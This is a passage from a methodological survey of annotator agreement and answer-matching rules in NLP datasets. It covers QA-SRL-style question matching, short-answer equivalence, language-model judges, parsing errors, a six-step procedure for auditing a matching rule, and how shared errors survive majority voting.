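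If Klein and colleagues did count roles this way, two workers would get credit for both asking who did something, even if they named different people. The subject and direct object are also obvious things to ask about, so careless workers would often match by chance. The consolidated role score of 80.5 is therefore not evidence that QANom's workers agreed on questions better than QA-SRL's did.

### Equivalent answers that the span rule rejected

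Changing how questions match does nothing for answers that fail to match. Klein and colleagues compared QANom annotations of 47 sentences with NomBank, in which experts had labelled the arguments of nouns. Automatic matching found 128 NomBank arguments that the QANom workers had apparently missed, and the researchers checked each one:

| Reason for the apparent miss | Arguments |
|---|---|
| The noun was outside QANom's scope | 63 |
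| NomBank's scheme differed, or QANom's questions could not express the relation | 29 |
| The workers had marked the argument, but the span rule rejected the match | 21 |
| The workers had missed the argument | 15 |

Of the 36 apparent misses on arguments within QANom's scope and format, the span rule caused more than the workers did, even though the threshold of 0.3 is lenient.

The paper's corrected precision of 86% implies that the automatic comparison found about 116 matches. The span rule therefore rejected about 21 of 137 equivalent pairs, or 15%. The rejection rate between two groups of QANom workers is probably lower, because both groups followed the same guide, whereas NomBank's experts had their own conventions for where an argument begins and ends.

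### Merged question openings in QADiscourse

QADiscourse covers relations between clauses, such as cause, time and contrast. A worker picks one of 17 question openings, such as "What is the reason" or "Despite what", then completes the question and its answer mostly by copying words from the sentence. The opening is the label, so workers cannot vary its grammar as they can in QA-SRL.

They can still ask about a relation from either end. One sentence in the dataset reports that there were no fare hikes because fares had gone up the month before. Two questions express this:

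- "What is the reason there were no fare hikes announced?", answered by the clause about the earlier increase.
- A question that opens with "What is the result of" and goes on to describe the earlier increase, answered by "There were no fare hikes announced".

The answers share no words, so QA-SRL's span rule would find no match. Pyatkin and colleagues instead pool the words of each question and its answer, leave out the question's opening, and require an IoU of at least 0.5. In their full wording, the two pairs here share 15 of 18 distinct words, for an IoU of 0.83. "Reason" and "result" are reversed forms of one relation, so the rule merges them into a single label. "Before" and "after" are another reversed pair. Some relations, such as contrast, are symmetric, so either clause can go in the question.

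Merging can also hide real disagreement. The rule ignores which clause is in the question and which is in the answer, so as described it would match pairs from two workers who disagreed about which event caused the other. It also pools the words of the question and answer, so if two workers ask the same ten-word question and give completely different four-word answers, the IoU is 10/18, or 0.56, and the pairs match.

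Pyatkin and colleagues report these scores, each averaged over three samples of about 60 sentences:

| | Individual workers | Consolidated |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answer pairs that match, ignoring the opening (F1) | 76.87 | 87.44 |
| Matched pairs whose openings also match (accuracy) | 56.64 | 65.46 |

The second row is a share of the pairs that already matched, whereas QA-SRL's labelled F1 also counts everything that failed to match, so the 65.46 is not directly comparable with QA-SRL's 67.8. Multiplying the two rows gives a rough equivalent of labelled F1, about 44 for individual workers and 57 for consolidated annotations. Converting QA-SRL's 67.8 instead gives matching questions for 81% or 85% of the matched answers. Both conversions show that labels agree less often in QADiscourse than in QA-SRL, even with a rule that ignores wording.

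### Omissions and controversy

Klein and colleagues conjecture that consolidation raises agreement in proportion to how much of the disagreement comes from individual workers missing arguments. A second worker can supply a missed argument, but adding workers does not resolve disagreements between careful readers.

Arguments of nouns are easier to miss than arguments of verbs. By a measure based on grammatical distance, 43% of the arguments in QANom have no close link to the noun, compared with 29% for the verbs in QA-SRL. Consolidation removed about 30% of the shortfall in span agreement for nouns and about 21% for verbs, which fits the conjecture.

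Deciding whether a noun names an event provides another check, because it requires judgement rather than search. If three people had judged independently and with equal accuracy, a majority vote would have raised agreement from 82% to about 94%. Agreement rose only to 85.6%, which suggests that the difficult nouns were difficult for everyone. Klein and colleagues examined the event nouns their workers had missed relative to NomBank and found that most were borderline.

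In QADiscourse, consolidation removed 46% of the shortfall for matching pairs but only 20% for the openings. Some of the gain for openings may also come from the scoring rule. The reviewer keeps every correct question, and when several questions cover the same relation, one shared opening is enough for a match. Suppose two openings are both valid and each worker picks one at random. Two workers match half the time, but two pooled pairs of workers match 87.5% of the time, because they fail only when everyone in one pair chose one opening and everyone in the other pair chose the other.

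The most direct evidence comes from *QA-Adj* (Pesahov, Klein and Dagan, 2023), which scored each stage of its annotation against a reference set of 300 adjectives. Recall rose from 72.2 for individual workers to 89.3 for consolidated annotations, while precision rose only from 72.3 to 75.8. For questions about what an adjective applies to, such as "active *in politics*", precision fell from 46.1 to 43.4 while recall rose from 64.4 to 82.6. The reviewers added what one worker had missed but kept most of what the workers had wrongly included. The reference set was a corrected version of the same workers' annotations, so it probably favoured the consolidated stage, but that would not explain why precision improved so much less than recall.

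### Contrast, concession and other label disagreements

After consolidation, about 35% of the matched pairs in QADiscourse still did not share a question opening. Some of these disagreements concern contrast and concession. For the invented sentence "Most shops closed, but the bakery stayed open", one worker might ask "What is contrasted with the bakery staying open?" and another "Despite what did the bakery stay open?" The second question implies that the bakery was expected to close too, while the first only notes a difference.

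Both readings are reasonable, but they differ in meaning, so counting them as different is not a false rejection. Experts also have trouble here, and the same ambiguity is described in the manual for the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), an expert-labelled corpus from which Pyatkin and colleagues took their relations. Pyatkin and colleagues compared crowd annotations of 60 sentences with the PDTB and found three confusions of this kind. They give no equivalent count for one group of workers against another.

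Confusion between contrast and concession questions can explain only a small part of the 35%. About 3% of the dataset's questions begin with "Despite what" and about 2% with "What is contrasted with". Even if every contrast question from one group were paired with a concession question from the other, this would account for only about 4 of the 35 percentage points.

"In what manner" is a more likely source of disagreement because it opens a quarter of all questions and workers often misused it. Pyatkin and colleagues matched some of their questions to free-form questions that other workers had written about the same sentences. Of 19 "In what manner" questions, only one matched a question beginning with "How". For a sentence about a man with friends in every political party, one worker asked in what manner he had friends, but the free-form question began with "Where". When a second group chooses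 a better opening, the disagreement is real and one label is wrong.

Other mismatches involve two labels that are both true. One sentence says a man joined a company's board, filling a vacancy left by a death. Workers wrote one question asking what this happened after and another asking the reason for it. If one group had kept only the question about time and the other only the question about cause, the rule would have counted a disagreement even though neither had made a mistake.

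A comparison with the paper's first author, who labelled 25 sentences, suggests that the disagreements are scattered. The consolidated openings matched the author's on 80% of matched pairs. If two groups each differ from the author on 20% of pairs, independently of each other, they should agree on at least 64%, close to the measured 65.46%. They would have agreed more often if both had favoured the same alternative labels. This evidence is weak because, with so few sentences, the 80% has a margin of error of at least ten points.

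The evidence does not show how many of the mismatches are errors and how many are choices between acceptable labels. Pyatkin and colleagues are also generous in what they accept. They list 36 relations that their workers found and the PDTB lacks, and describe them as appropriate. In one, the question is in what manner American officials reduced aid, and the answer is that they "sharply reduced aid".

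### Fixed question types for adjectives and nouns

QA-Adj removes nearly all disagreement about wording by giving workers four question types: what the adjective describes, what it applies to, what the comparison is with, and to what degree it holds. Two answers match if they belong to the same type and have an IoU above 0.3. Agreement nevertheless varied widely:

| Question type | Agreement (F1) |
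|---|---|
| What the adjective describes | 76.0 |
| To what degree | 41.3 |
| What it applies to | 37.0 |
| Compared with what | 29.8 |

Pesahov and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to sentences that contain no clear answer, where some workers asked a question anyway. These workers really disagree about whether there is anything to mark, so no rule for comparing questions could remove the disagreement. F1 also ignores the many adjectives for which both workers correctly asked nothing. If each worker found something the adjective applies to in 10% of cases, an F1 of 0.37 would still mean that, for at least 87% of adjectives, they agreed on whether to ask a question.

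Two of the researchers agreed with an F1 of 77.9 on the three harder types. Both were correcting the same consolidated annotations, which made agreement more likely than if each had annotated from scratch.

The span rule also counts some disagreements as matches. In a sample of 50 answers that needed a qualifying phrase, both workers included it in 26, only one did in 16, and neither did in 8. "Right stems" and "right stems of retroflexes" match, with an IoU of 0.5, although the missing words determine which stems are meant. "Routes" and "routes for complex molecules" do not match because their IoU is only 0.25.

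In *QA-Noun*, Tseytlin, Roit and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to nouns in general and found that fixed question types can overlap. For an album from 1971, "What is the year of the album?" and "When is the album?" are both correct but belong to different types. During development, they merged types that workers often confused, but some overlap remained. They therefore stopped comparing questions automatically and had two experts judge whether each question with a matched answer described the relation correctly.

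This avoids rejecting a correct question just because the reference has a different one, but it measures whether a label is acceptable, not whether two people would choose the same label. Tseytlin and colleagues used it to evaluate a language model, whose questions were correct 58.5% of the time. Their human annotators were trained in-house staff, not crowd workers, and they report agreement between them only on answer spans. Consolidated annotations from separate pairs of annotators had an F1 of 72.8 on 90 nouns.

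### Matching questions in Hebrew, Russian and French

Role mapping depends on the slots of the English question template, so it does not carry over directly to other languages. The rules that Davidov and colleagues used in Hebrew, Russian and French, which accept either identical questions or similar ones, need no template. The choice of rule made a large difference to the scores of the models they had trained separately for each language:

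| Language | Answers only (F1) | Answers and identical questions (F1) | Answers and similar questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 63.0 | 30.1 | 51.7 |
| Russian | 65.7 | 25.4 | 58.1 |
| French | 65.9 | 23.1 | 57.2 |

In French, 35% of the matched answers had identical questions and 87% had similar ones. Davidov and colleagues chose the similarity threshold, 0.78, using only Hebrew questions and assumed it would suit Russian and French, so its error rates in those two languages are unknown.

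Annotators also separated differences in form from differences in meaning. They corrected automatically translated question-answer pairs to create the reference data, and flagged substantial changes but not stylistic ones. Scored this way, the uncorrected French pairs had an F1 of 87.0 for answers alone and 73.1 for answers with questions. In Russian, the scores were 78.1 and 60.3. Rewording did not count as an error, so the lower scores with questions included reflect questions that the annotators considered wrong. All of these scores compare automatic output with reference annotations, so they do not measure agreement between two Hebrew, Russian or French annotators.

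## Short answers and the judging of equivalence

In most question-answering benchmarks, the label is a short answer such as a name, a date or a phrase. There is no template to compare slot by slot, so a matching rule can compare only the words. Researchers mostly use two rules. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, usually after a program has removed punctuation and words like "the". Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It uses the same formula as for marked spans but counts words instead of marks, so the score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. When a question has several reference answers, the answer gets the highest of its scores against them.

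Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, collected cases where both rules fail. Their examples come from SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs:

| Question (shortened) | Reference | Answer | F1 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806? | Napoleon's | Napoleon | 0 | Yes |
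| How much will sea levels rise by 2100? | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | Yes |
| What types of teachers are retiring most? | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | Yes |
| Besides sun, what is typical of Southern California's weather? | infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | No |
| How are NP and co-NP believed to be related? | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.83 | No |

Exact match rejects all five answers, three of them wrongly. No F1 cut-off separates the three acceptable answers from the other two, because the highest-scoring answer is a wrong one that shares five of its six words with the reference.

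### A definition that depends on the question

Under Bulian and colleagues' definition, one answer can replace another if it contains at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. Which information is relevant depends on the question. For example, "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" only because the question already asks about teachers. Relevance occasionally depends on the source paragraph too. "Queen Bees" can replace "women" in an answer about who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world, because Tesla used the phrase as a metaphor for them. Of 100 examples the researchers inspected, only 2% to 3% required a closer look at the paragraph.

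The definition is also asymmetric. For a question about which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, the reference was "HIV/AIDS", and raters accepted an answer that also listed the use of immunosuppressive medication. If the longer answer had been the reference, the shorter one would have left out a cause.

This asymmetry suits a benchmark that scores systems, since a system should not lose points for improving on the reference. It is a problem when measuring agreement between two workers, because neither answer is the reference and the result could depend on which answer comes first. Researchers can avoid this by testing each pair in both directions and requiring both tests to pass. They should report that they used this rule, because accepting a pair that passes in either direction gives a higher agreement figure.

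Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 human ratings of answers that had failed exact match, and 55% of the ratings were "equivalent". They then used the ratings to rescore three systems:

| System | Exact match | Word-overlap F1 | Human judgement | Acceptable answers that exact match rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 14% |
| XLNet | 88.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 | 8% |
| LUKE | 89.8 | 95.0 | 96.8 | 7% |

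The last column is calculated from the others. BiDAF is the oldest and weakest of the three, and exact match wrongly rejected its answers about twice as often as LUKE's. Exact match also put LUKE 1.2 points ahead of XLNet, but that lead shrank to 0.1 when people judged the answers. Raters saw only the answers that failed exact match, so every exact match counts as correct in the human scores.

Adding reference answers reduces the problem. BiDAF's F1 was 73.3 against a single reference and 80.8 against all references, which averaged about three per question. Each extra reference adds another annotator's wording, so keeping several answers instead of voting for one makes matching less strict.

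The researchers also trained a small language model, BEM, to predict the ratings. On test pairs, it agreed with the raters 90% of the time, compared with 83% for F1 with the best cut-off. A symmetric version of BEM agreed only 85% of the time, which suggests that direction matters in practice. Including the question improved accuracy less than the definition might suggest. On XLNet's answers, BEM was right 89.3% of the time when given only the two answers and 90.7% when also given the question.

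### Why people answer the same visual question differently

In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) compared people with each other, rather than with systems as the SQuAD ratings do. They took 44,955 questions about images, each with ten crowd answers that were not all identical. About two-thirds of the questions came from blind people who had photographed something and asked about it. For each question, five other workers ticked every reason they saw for the differences between the answers. A reason counted if at least two workers chose it.

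| Reason | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The question or image has more than one valid interpretation | 81.3% |
| Answers differ in level of detail ("plane" and "Boeing") | 72.9% |
| Answers are synonyms ("round" and "circular") | 68.3% |
| Someone gave a careless answer to a simple question | 1.1% |

The paper is inconsistent about the middle two rows. It gives these percentages in this order, but elsewhere ranks synonyms above level of detail.

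A question counts under "synonyms" whether its workers had in mind one synonymous pair or forty of the 45 pairs that ten answers form, so the 68.3% figure is not the share of disagreements that were false rejections. More than half of the questions had exactly three reasons for their differing answers. In 75% of the blind people's questions and 80% of the others, the workers attributed the differences to both the answers and the question or image. Very few questions had differences that came from the answers alone, so a rule that merged every synonym would seldom bring all ten answers together.

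A follow-up study, *VQA Therapy* (2023), supports this caution. It examined whether the different answers to a question referred to the same part of the image. Even when the answers referred to different parts, synonyms were among the most common reasons workers selected for the differences, along with ambiguity and level of detail. Many questions therefore mix equivalent answers with answers about different things.

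Bhattacharya and colleagues infer from the low figure for careless answers that better spam detection would help much less than clearer questions or better handling of synonyms and detail. However, the figure depends on crowd workers' judgments of other crowd workers.

### The 56 mismatches in SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published to test language models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that two trained annotators answered each question independently, and that a question stayed in the benchmark only if a language model judged that their answers agreed. As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the surviving questions. A grader based on ChatGPT compared these answers with the reference answers and marked 56 as wrong.

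The researchers read all 56 cases. In 15, the grader had rejected a correct answer. In seven, the annotator had answered incompletely, for example by giving only a year when the question asked for month and year. In six, the annotator had contradicted the source they cited. The remaining 28 exposed faults in the benchmark.

| Answers counted | Number | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the grader | 944 | 94.4% |
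| Plus 15 that the grader wrongly rejected | 959 | 95.9% |
| Plus 7 incomplete answers | 966 | 96.6% |
| Plus 6 that contradicted their source | 972 | 97.2% |

Only the first correction concerns the matching rule, so 95.9% is the best estimate here of agreement between the third annotator and the reference. The incomplete and misread answers did differ from the reference, so adding them to the figure changes what it measures. The final 97.2% is the share of questions in which the check found no fault, so it relates to validity, whereas the 95.9% relates to reliability.

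The grader wrongly rejected 15 of 959 matching answers (1.6%). Those 15 made up 27% of the apparent disagreements because there were so few real ones.

The audit did not cover the 944 accepted answers. Wei and colleagues state that they assumed the grader accepted no wrong answers when they estimated that about 3% of questions were faulty. In a separate check, they read 300 of the grader's decisions on language models' answers, 100 for each of its three grades ("correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted"), and disagreed with two. They do not say which grades those two had. If both were wrong answers graded as correct, the same 2% error rate would mean about 19 false acceptances among the 944. That would more than cancel the correction for the 15 false rejections and lower agreement from 95.9% to 94.0%.

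All these figures are also high because the benchmark had already dropped questions on which the first two annotators disagreed. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a similar Korean benchmark, reports agreement before such filtering. Annotators from separate crowdsourcing platforms disagreed on 338 of 1,501 questions, an agreement rate of 77.5%.

Some of the 28 faults would look like factual disagreements to anyone who saw only the answers. One question asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether to drive or fly. Another asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at an exhibition, but it was shown in both 2014 and 2015. The question should be rewritten, or the benchmark should store both answers. A looser matching rule would be the wrong remedy, because 2014 and 2015 are both correct but not equivalent.

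For numerical answers, the right tolerance depends on the quantity. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) removed an instruction that required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure and added an acceptable range to each numerical reference. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the reference is 33.7738 and the range is 33.7586 to 33.8022. Adding ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4. Its score rose by about as much, from 54.0 to 56.1, when the researchers corrected or removed non-numerical questions with conflicting sources.

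### People disagree about equivalence too

Every correction described so far treats a human verdict on equivalence as the truth. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely two people's verdicts agree. It adapted the rules of quiz competitions, where people have judged for decades whether an answer is close enough, and gave them to crowd workers with examples. The rules accept "Sep 2, 1945" for the year the Second World War ended, because extra correct detail does no harm, but reject "a rock" for "a boulder", because a rock can be any size.

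Two workers judged each of 6,626 pairs that had failed exact match. They disagreed on 801 (12.1%), with an alpha of 0.75. Bulian and colleagues' raters disagreed less often, at 8%, with an alpha of 0.84. Experts also reverse their own decisions, as in the rulings Li and colleagues collected from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* In one case, the judges first rejected "endoscope" where the expected answer was "laparoscope", then accepted it.

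If both workers were equally accurate and made independent errors, a disagreement rate of 12.1% would mean that each was wrong on about 6.5% of pairs. Errors at this rate would change the corrected agreement only slightly. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the strict rule rejected 239, of which 190 were equivalent. A judge with this error rate would count about 181 of the 239 as equivalent, so the corrected agreement would be about 94.2% instead of 95.1%. The strict rule alone gives 76.1%. A majority vote of three such judges would lower the error rate to about 1.2% if their errors were independent.

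Judgements are less stable when the answers are whole sentences. In *Answer Consolidation*, Zhou, Ning and colleagues (2022) built the QUASI dataset, in which three crowd workers sorted sentences from the web into groups that gave the same answer to a question. To test whether two sentences are equivalent, the researchers turn each into a yes-or-no question and check whether the other answers it. For "Is coffee good for your health?", one sentence says that coffee can make you slim down and another says that it helps with weight loss. Each answers "yes" to the other's question, so they are equivalent. A sentence about headaches answers neither. The test applies in both directions, unlike Bulian and colleagues' definition.

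The workers had passed a qualification test that 76% of candidates failed. They agreed on 84.8% of sentence pairs, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.46. Those two figures imply that chance agreement was about 72% and that workers put only about 17% of pairs in the same group, so most of the agreement was about sentences that were plainly different. They also imply that when one worker grouped two sentences together, another did so only about 55% of the time.

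Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only sentences whose grouping was unanimous, which left 24,006 of 37,588. They then examined 100 pairs that the workers had grouped together:

| What differed between the sentences | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Only capitals, punctuation or abbreviations | 9 |
| The surrounding sentence, but not the answer itself | 47 |
| Articles, tense or synonyms | 11 |
| The whole wording | 30 |
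| The researchers disagreed with the grouping | 3 |

A computer could match the first 56 by comparing strings if it were given the words that formed the answer. Thirty required understanding the meaning, and such cases probably made up a larger share of the pairs that the unanimity rule removed.

### Language models as judges

Many researchers now have a language model decide whether an answer matches the reference. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found that recent models do this well. On the MATH benchmark, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters reached a Scott's pi of 0.97 against a rule-based checker. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, scored 0.98 when it compared answers with the reference but only 0.72 when it judged correctness without one. On two other benchmarks, where people had graded the answers,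 models given the reference agreed with them about as well as the people agreed with each other.

A reference answer makes judging much easier, because the judge doesn't have to solve the problem. The judge model's age also matters. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes accepted "2018" for "March 25, 2018" when the question called for a full date. Chandak and colleagues say their method would have been far less convincing two years earlier.

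Later studies also report high overall agreement. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of finding small details in images, Gemini 3.1 Pro judges only the answers that fail exact match. Human reviewers checked 1,800 responses and agreed with the automatic result on more than 95% in each of six model runs. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared a GPT-5 judge with exact rules on 70,431 answers to questions with whole-number solutions, and the two agreed on 99.31%.

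In *KCSAT-ML*, the judge and the rules disagreed in 483 cases. The judge accepted an answer that the rules rejected in 351 of them and did the reverse in 132. This ratio of 2.7 to 1 suggests that the judge has a small tendency to accept more answers than the rules do, although the paper concludes that it has no systematic tendency either way. The net effect is only 0.3 percentage points. Someone would have to read the disagreements to find out whether the judge was too lenient or the rules too strict. The comparison also leaves out the responses with the least standard format, because the rules could find a final answer in only 74% of responses.

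Overall agreement can hide a lopsided pattern of errors. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, published the full table for its model judge:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The language model judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted (10.8 of 72.0 percentage points) and accepted 3% of those they rejected (0.9 of 28.0 points). As a result, it marked 62.1% of the tested system's answers correct, while people marked 72.0% correct. One cause was that the judge rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough for it, so a language model can also act as a strict matching rule. Kappa between the judge and people works out at 0.74, below the 0.88 between the two human raters.

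Rule-based checkers are often stricter still. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), one such checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, and did worst on lists and free text. This comparison treats Gemini's verdicts as correct and leaves out the answers Gemini rejected, so it cannot reveal false acceptances by either method. *TinyV* (2025) used a more cautious test, counting a rejection as false only if two language models both judged the answer correct. By this test, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and most of these differed from the reference answer in language, formatting or notation.

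A judge's instructions can matter as much as the model. SimpleQA's grader must distinguish wrong answers from non-attempts. In *KoSimpleQA*, a grader using the original instructions agreed with experts on 75.3% of these decisions. Adding three counterexamples to the instructions raised agreement to 97.6%, measured on a single model's output. More elaborate methods still make errors, and *AutoVerifier*, which outperformed earlier checkers on four benchmarks, averaged 93.05% accuracy.

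A second language model is only a limited check on the first, because the two may make the same errors. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), individual model judges agreed with human graders at a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81, close to the agreement between humans, but about two-thirds of the judges' errors were shared. People also disagreed more often on the answers that divided the judges, so disagreement between judges can direct human reviewers to the hard cases, but it won't uncover the errors that both judges make.

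The formula that corrects for a matching rule's two error rates also works for a model judge. If the judge made errors on another system's answers at the rates from *Beyond Case Law*, a judged accuracy of 70% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 82%. Lee and colleagues prove that this correction stays unbiased when the hand-checked sample has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the benchmark, whereas some newer methods become biased. They also identify conditions under which a model judge plus a hand-checked sample gives a more precise estimate than human grading alone.

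A weak judge needs a larger sample of checked answers. Under Lee and colleagues' approximate condition, the correction reduces bias after a few checked answers if the judge is right 90% of the time, but takes about a hundred if it is right 55% of the time. A usefully narrow confidence interval requires many more. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a set of biology questions on which diagnostic checks showed that a comparison between systems was unreliable but offered no complete remedy. The correction in that paper applies only to yes-or-no verdicts, not to graded scales.

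### Disagreements that come from parsing

A program usually has to extract two answers from longer text before any rule can compare them. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can change scores on MATH by up to 10 points. Someone who sees only the final verdicts cannot tell an extraction failure from a real disagreement.

Wang (2026) compared automated labels with a human audit in *MIRROR*, a benchmark of how well language models know their own limits. The auditor labelled 420 items without seeing the automated labels. On one test, which checks whether models notice a false premise in a question, the two sets of labels agreed on 84.1% of 220 items, with a kappa of 0.743, which many papers would report as substantial agreement. When the auditor reviewed the 35 disagreements, all of them turned out to be parsing errors, though many papers would have attributed them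 to difficult items.

This is good evidence that the kappa of 0.743 did not reflect differences of judgement, but weaker evidence that the labels were correct. The auditor was the benchmark's own author and could see both labels when deciding the cause of each disagreement. Uncorrected parsing errors also produce wrong labels, so benchmark developers should fix the parser and recompute the scores. Across all 420 items, Wang reports 42 disagreements, 40 of them parsing errors, though the published agreement rates imply 43 disagreements.

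### How to audit a matching rule

Many checks cover only the pairs that a rule rejected. SimpleQA's third-annotator check did this, and so does *SAGE-QA* (2026), which uses a language model to rescore answers that failed exact match on a version of SQuAD. Rescoring only rejected pairs can only raise the agreement figure, because it misses any pairs that the rule wrongly accepted.

*Asking the Right Questions* (2025) used a language model to match questions in expert-written medical referral templates with those in templates that other models generated. Three clinicians rated 94.1% of the accepted matches as full matches, 4.6% as partial and 1.3% as wrong. Among 56 expert questions that the model had left unmatched, they found one that it should have matched. The clinicians gave identical ratings 86.9% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.904 but an alpha of only 0.612, a gap one would expect when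 nearly every item falls into one category.

An audit along these lines has six steps:

1. **Write down what counts as equivalent.** The standard should cover level of detail, units, numerical tolerance and whether the test runs in one direction or both.
2. **Check the extraction.** Read a few dozen raw answers next to the text that the rule actually compared, and repair the parser before going on.
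3. **Draw two random samples,** one from the pairs that the rule accepted and one from those it rejected. If exact match has accepted some pairs and their equivalence is beyond doubt, leave them out of the sample and count them as correct.
4. **Judge the pairs blind.** Shuffle the samples together and hide the rule's verdicts. Have at least two people judge every pair independently, and a third settle their disagreements.
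5. **Calculate both error rates,** scaling each sample up to the number of pairs it represents.
6. **Publish the counts** along with the rates, the confidence intervals and the judges' agreement with each other.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong. Suppose a rule accepts 1,500 of 2,000 pairs, so that observed agreement is 75%. The judges read 200 accepted pairs and find 4 that are not equivalent, then read 200 rejected pairs and find 120 that are. Scaled up, the results are:

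| | Equivalent | Not equivalent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the rule | 1,470 | 30 | 1,500 |
| Rejected by the rule | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 1,770 | 230 | 2,000 |

True agreement is about 88.5%, give or take roughly two points. Of the 1,770 equivalent pairs, 300 were rejected, a false rejection rate of 17%. Of the 230 non-equivalent pairs, 30 were accepted, a false acceptance rate of 13%, although these made up only 2% of all accepted pairs. An audit of the rejected pairs alone would have put agreement at 90% and given no false acceptance rate.

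The estimate of 13% is based on four errors, so the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 27%. Reading more accepted pairs would narrow this range. Even a sample of 200 with no errors would still be compatible with an error rate of about 1.5% among the accepted pairs.

Random sampling is slow at finding rare faults, so a targeted search can also help. Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's grader mark each answer ten times with high randomness, then read the answers whose grades varied most. This revealed recurring problems, such as correct answers with extra information and approximately correct numbers. A sample chosen this way contains far more errors than a random one, so it is useful for improving a rule but not for estimating its error rates.

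After changing a rule, researchers should audit it again on new pairs, because it may fit the old ones too closely. They should also report separate rates for groups of answers that differ in style, as the answers from BiDAF and LUKE did. A single rate for both systems would have left part of the false gap between them.

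## What higher agreement does not show about label quality

Even with a perfect matching rule, agreement shows only that people gave the same labels. Voting cancels errors that workers make independently, but it keeps any error that most of them share.

### Errors that workers share

Suppose unclear instructions lead workers to misread 20% of the yes-or-no items in a dataset. Each worker is right 95% of the time on the other items, but only 5% of the time on the misread ones.

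| | One worker | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a separate worker or group | 90.5% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary items | 95% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy on misread items | 5% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy on all items | 77.0% | 79.9% |

A fifth of the labels are wrong even though consolidated agreement is almost perfect. Voting has also removed the occasional correct answers on the misread items, which might have alerted someone to the problem. When workers are more divided, voting can make the labels worse while increasing agreement. If only 40% of workers would label a type of item correctly, a majority of nine gets it right 27% of the time, but agreement rises from 52% between single workers to 61% between majorities.

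A misreading of this kind occurred in a study of German restaurant reviews, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026). Annotators marked which aspects of a restaurant each sentence judged, such as food or service, and whether the judgement was positive or negative. Two students labelled every aspect that a sentence did not mention as "neutral" instead of leaving it blank. Three students labelled each batch, and agreement fell sharply in two batches, which suggests that each of those included one of the two students. If both had worked on the same batch, they would have outvoted the third student and put their error into the dataset. The researchers later added a warning to the interface for crowd workers.

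Language models can share errors too. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) introduces a benchmark for tools that detect fabricated references in scientific papers. An audit against bibliographic databases found that 52 references labelled as fabricated were real. To test whether other raters would have made the same mistake, the researchers had three language models label these 52 references and 80 fabricated ones without seeing the existing labels. The majority vote was right on 97.5% of the fabricated references but only 32.7% of the real ones.

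The models' majority vote was right on 72% of the references, about the same as the average model, while the best model was right on 87%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right on about 82%. In 35 of its 37 errors, the majority vote labeled a real paper as fabricated.

The three models had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.24, so this is not a case of high agreement on wrong labels. The researchers also counted "uncertain" as "fabricated", which made errors on real papers more likely. The 52 papers were chosen because someone had already mislabelled them, so the models would probably do better on ordinary references. The result still shows that a second set of raters can repeat the errors of the first.

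Annotators can agree on a wrong label because they all follow the same flawed definition. About a quarter of the "fabricated" entries in *HALLMARK* cite a real work inaccurately, for example by naming the wrong conference. Annotators who followed the benchmark's definition would agree on these entries, but a conference that wants to catch only invented papers would consider many of the labels wrong. When the researchers counted flags on such entries as false accusations, 16 of the 20 detection systems changed rank, and a different system came first.

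Experts can also share errors. James warns that a group of similar experts may agree closely while reinforcing one another's biases, and that tight deadlines can raise agreement by pushing people towards the same superficial judgements. Finding a shared error requires comparing the labels with evidence from outside the group, such as a database or the judgement of a reader with a different background.

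### One model labelling five times

Donhauser and colleagues also compared labels from four sources on the same 1,000 training sentences. One source was a language model, Gemma 3, which labelled every sentence five times with the same instructions and different random seeds. The easier of the two tasks was to choose the aspect and the sentiment, and the harder one also required marking the words that named the aspect. To test the labels in practice, the researchers trained or prompted four systems per task with each set of labels and scored the systems' output against separate expert labels.

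| Source of labels | Agreement, easier task | Average system score, easier task | Agreement, harder task | Average system score, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 79.0 | 82.1 | 32.4 | 57.0 |
| Students | 63.4 | 82.2 | 50.5 | 61.4 |
| Language model | 97.2 | 81.8 | 90.2 | 62.5 |
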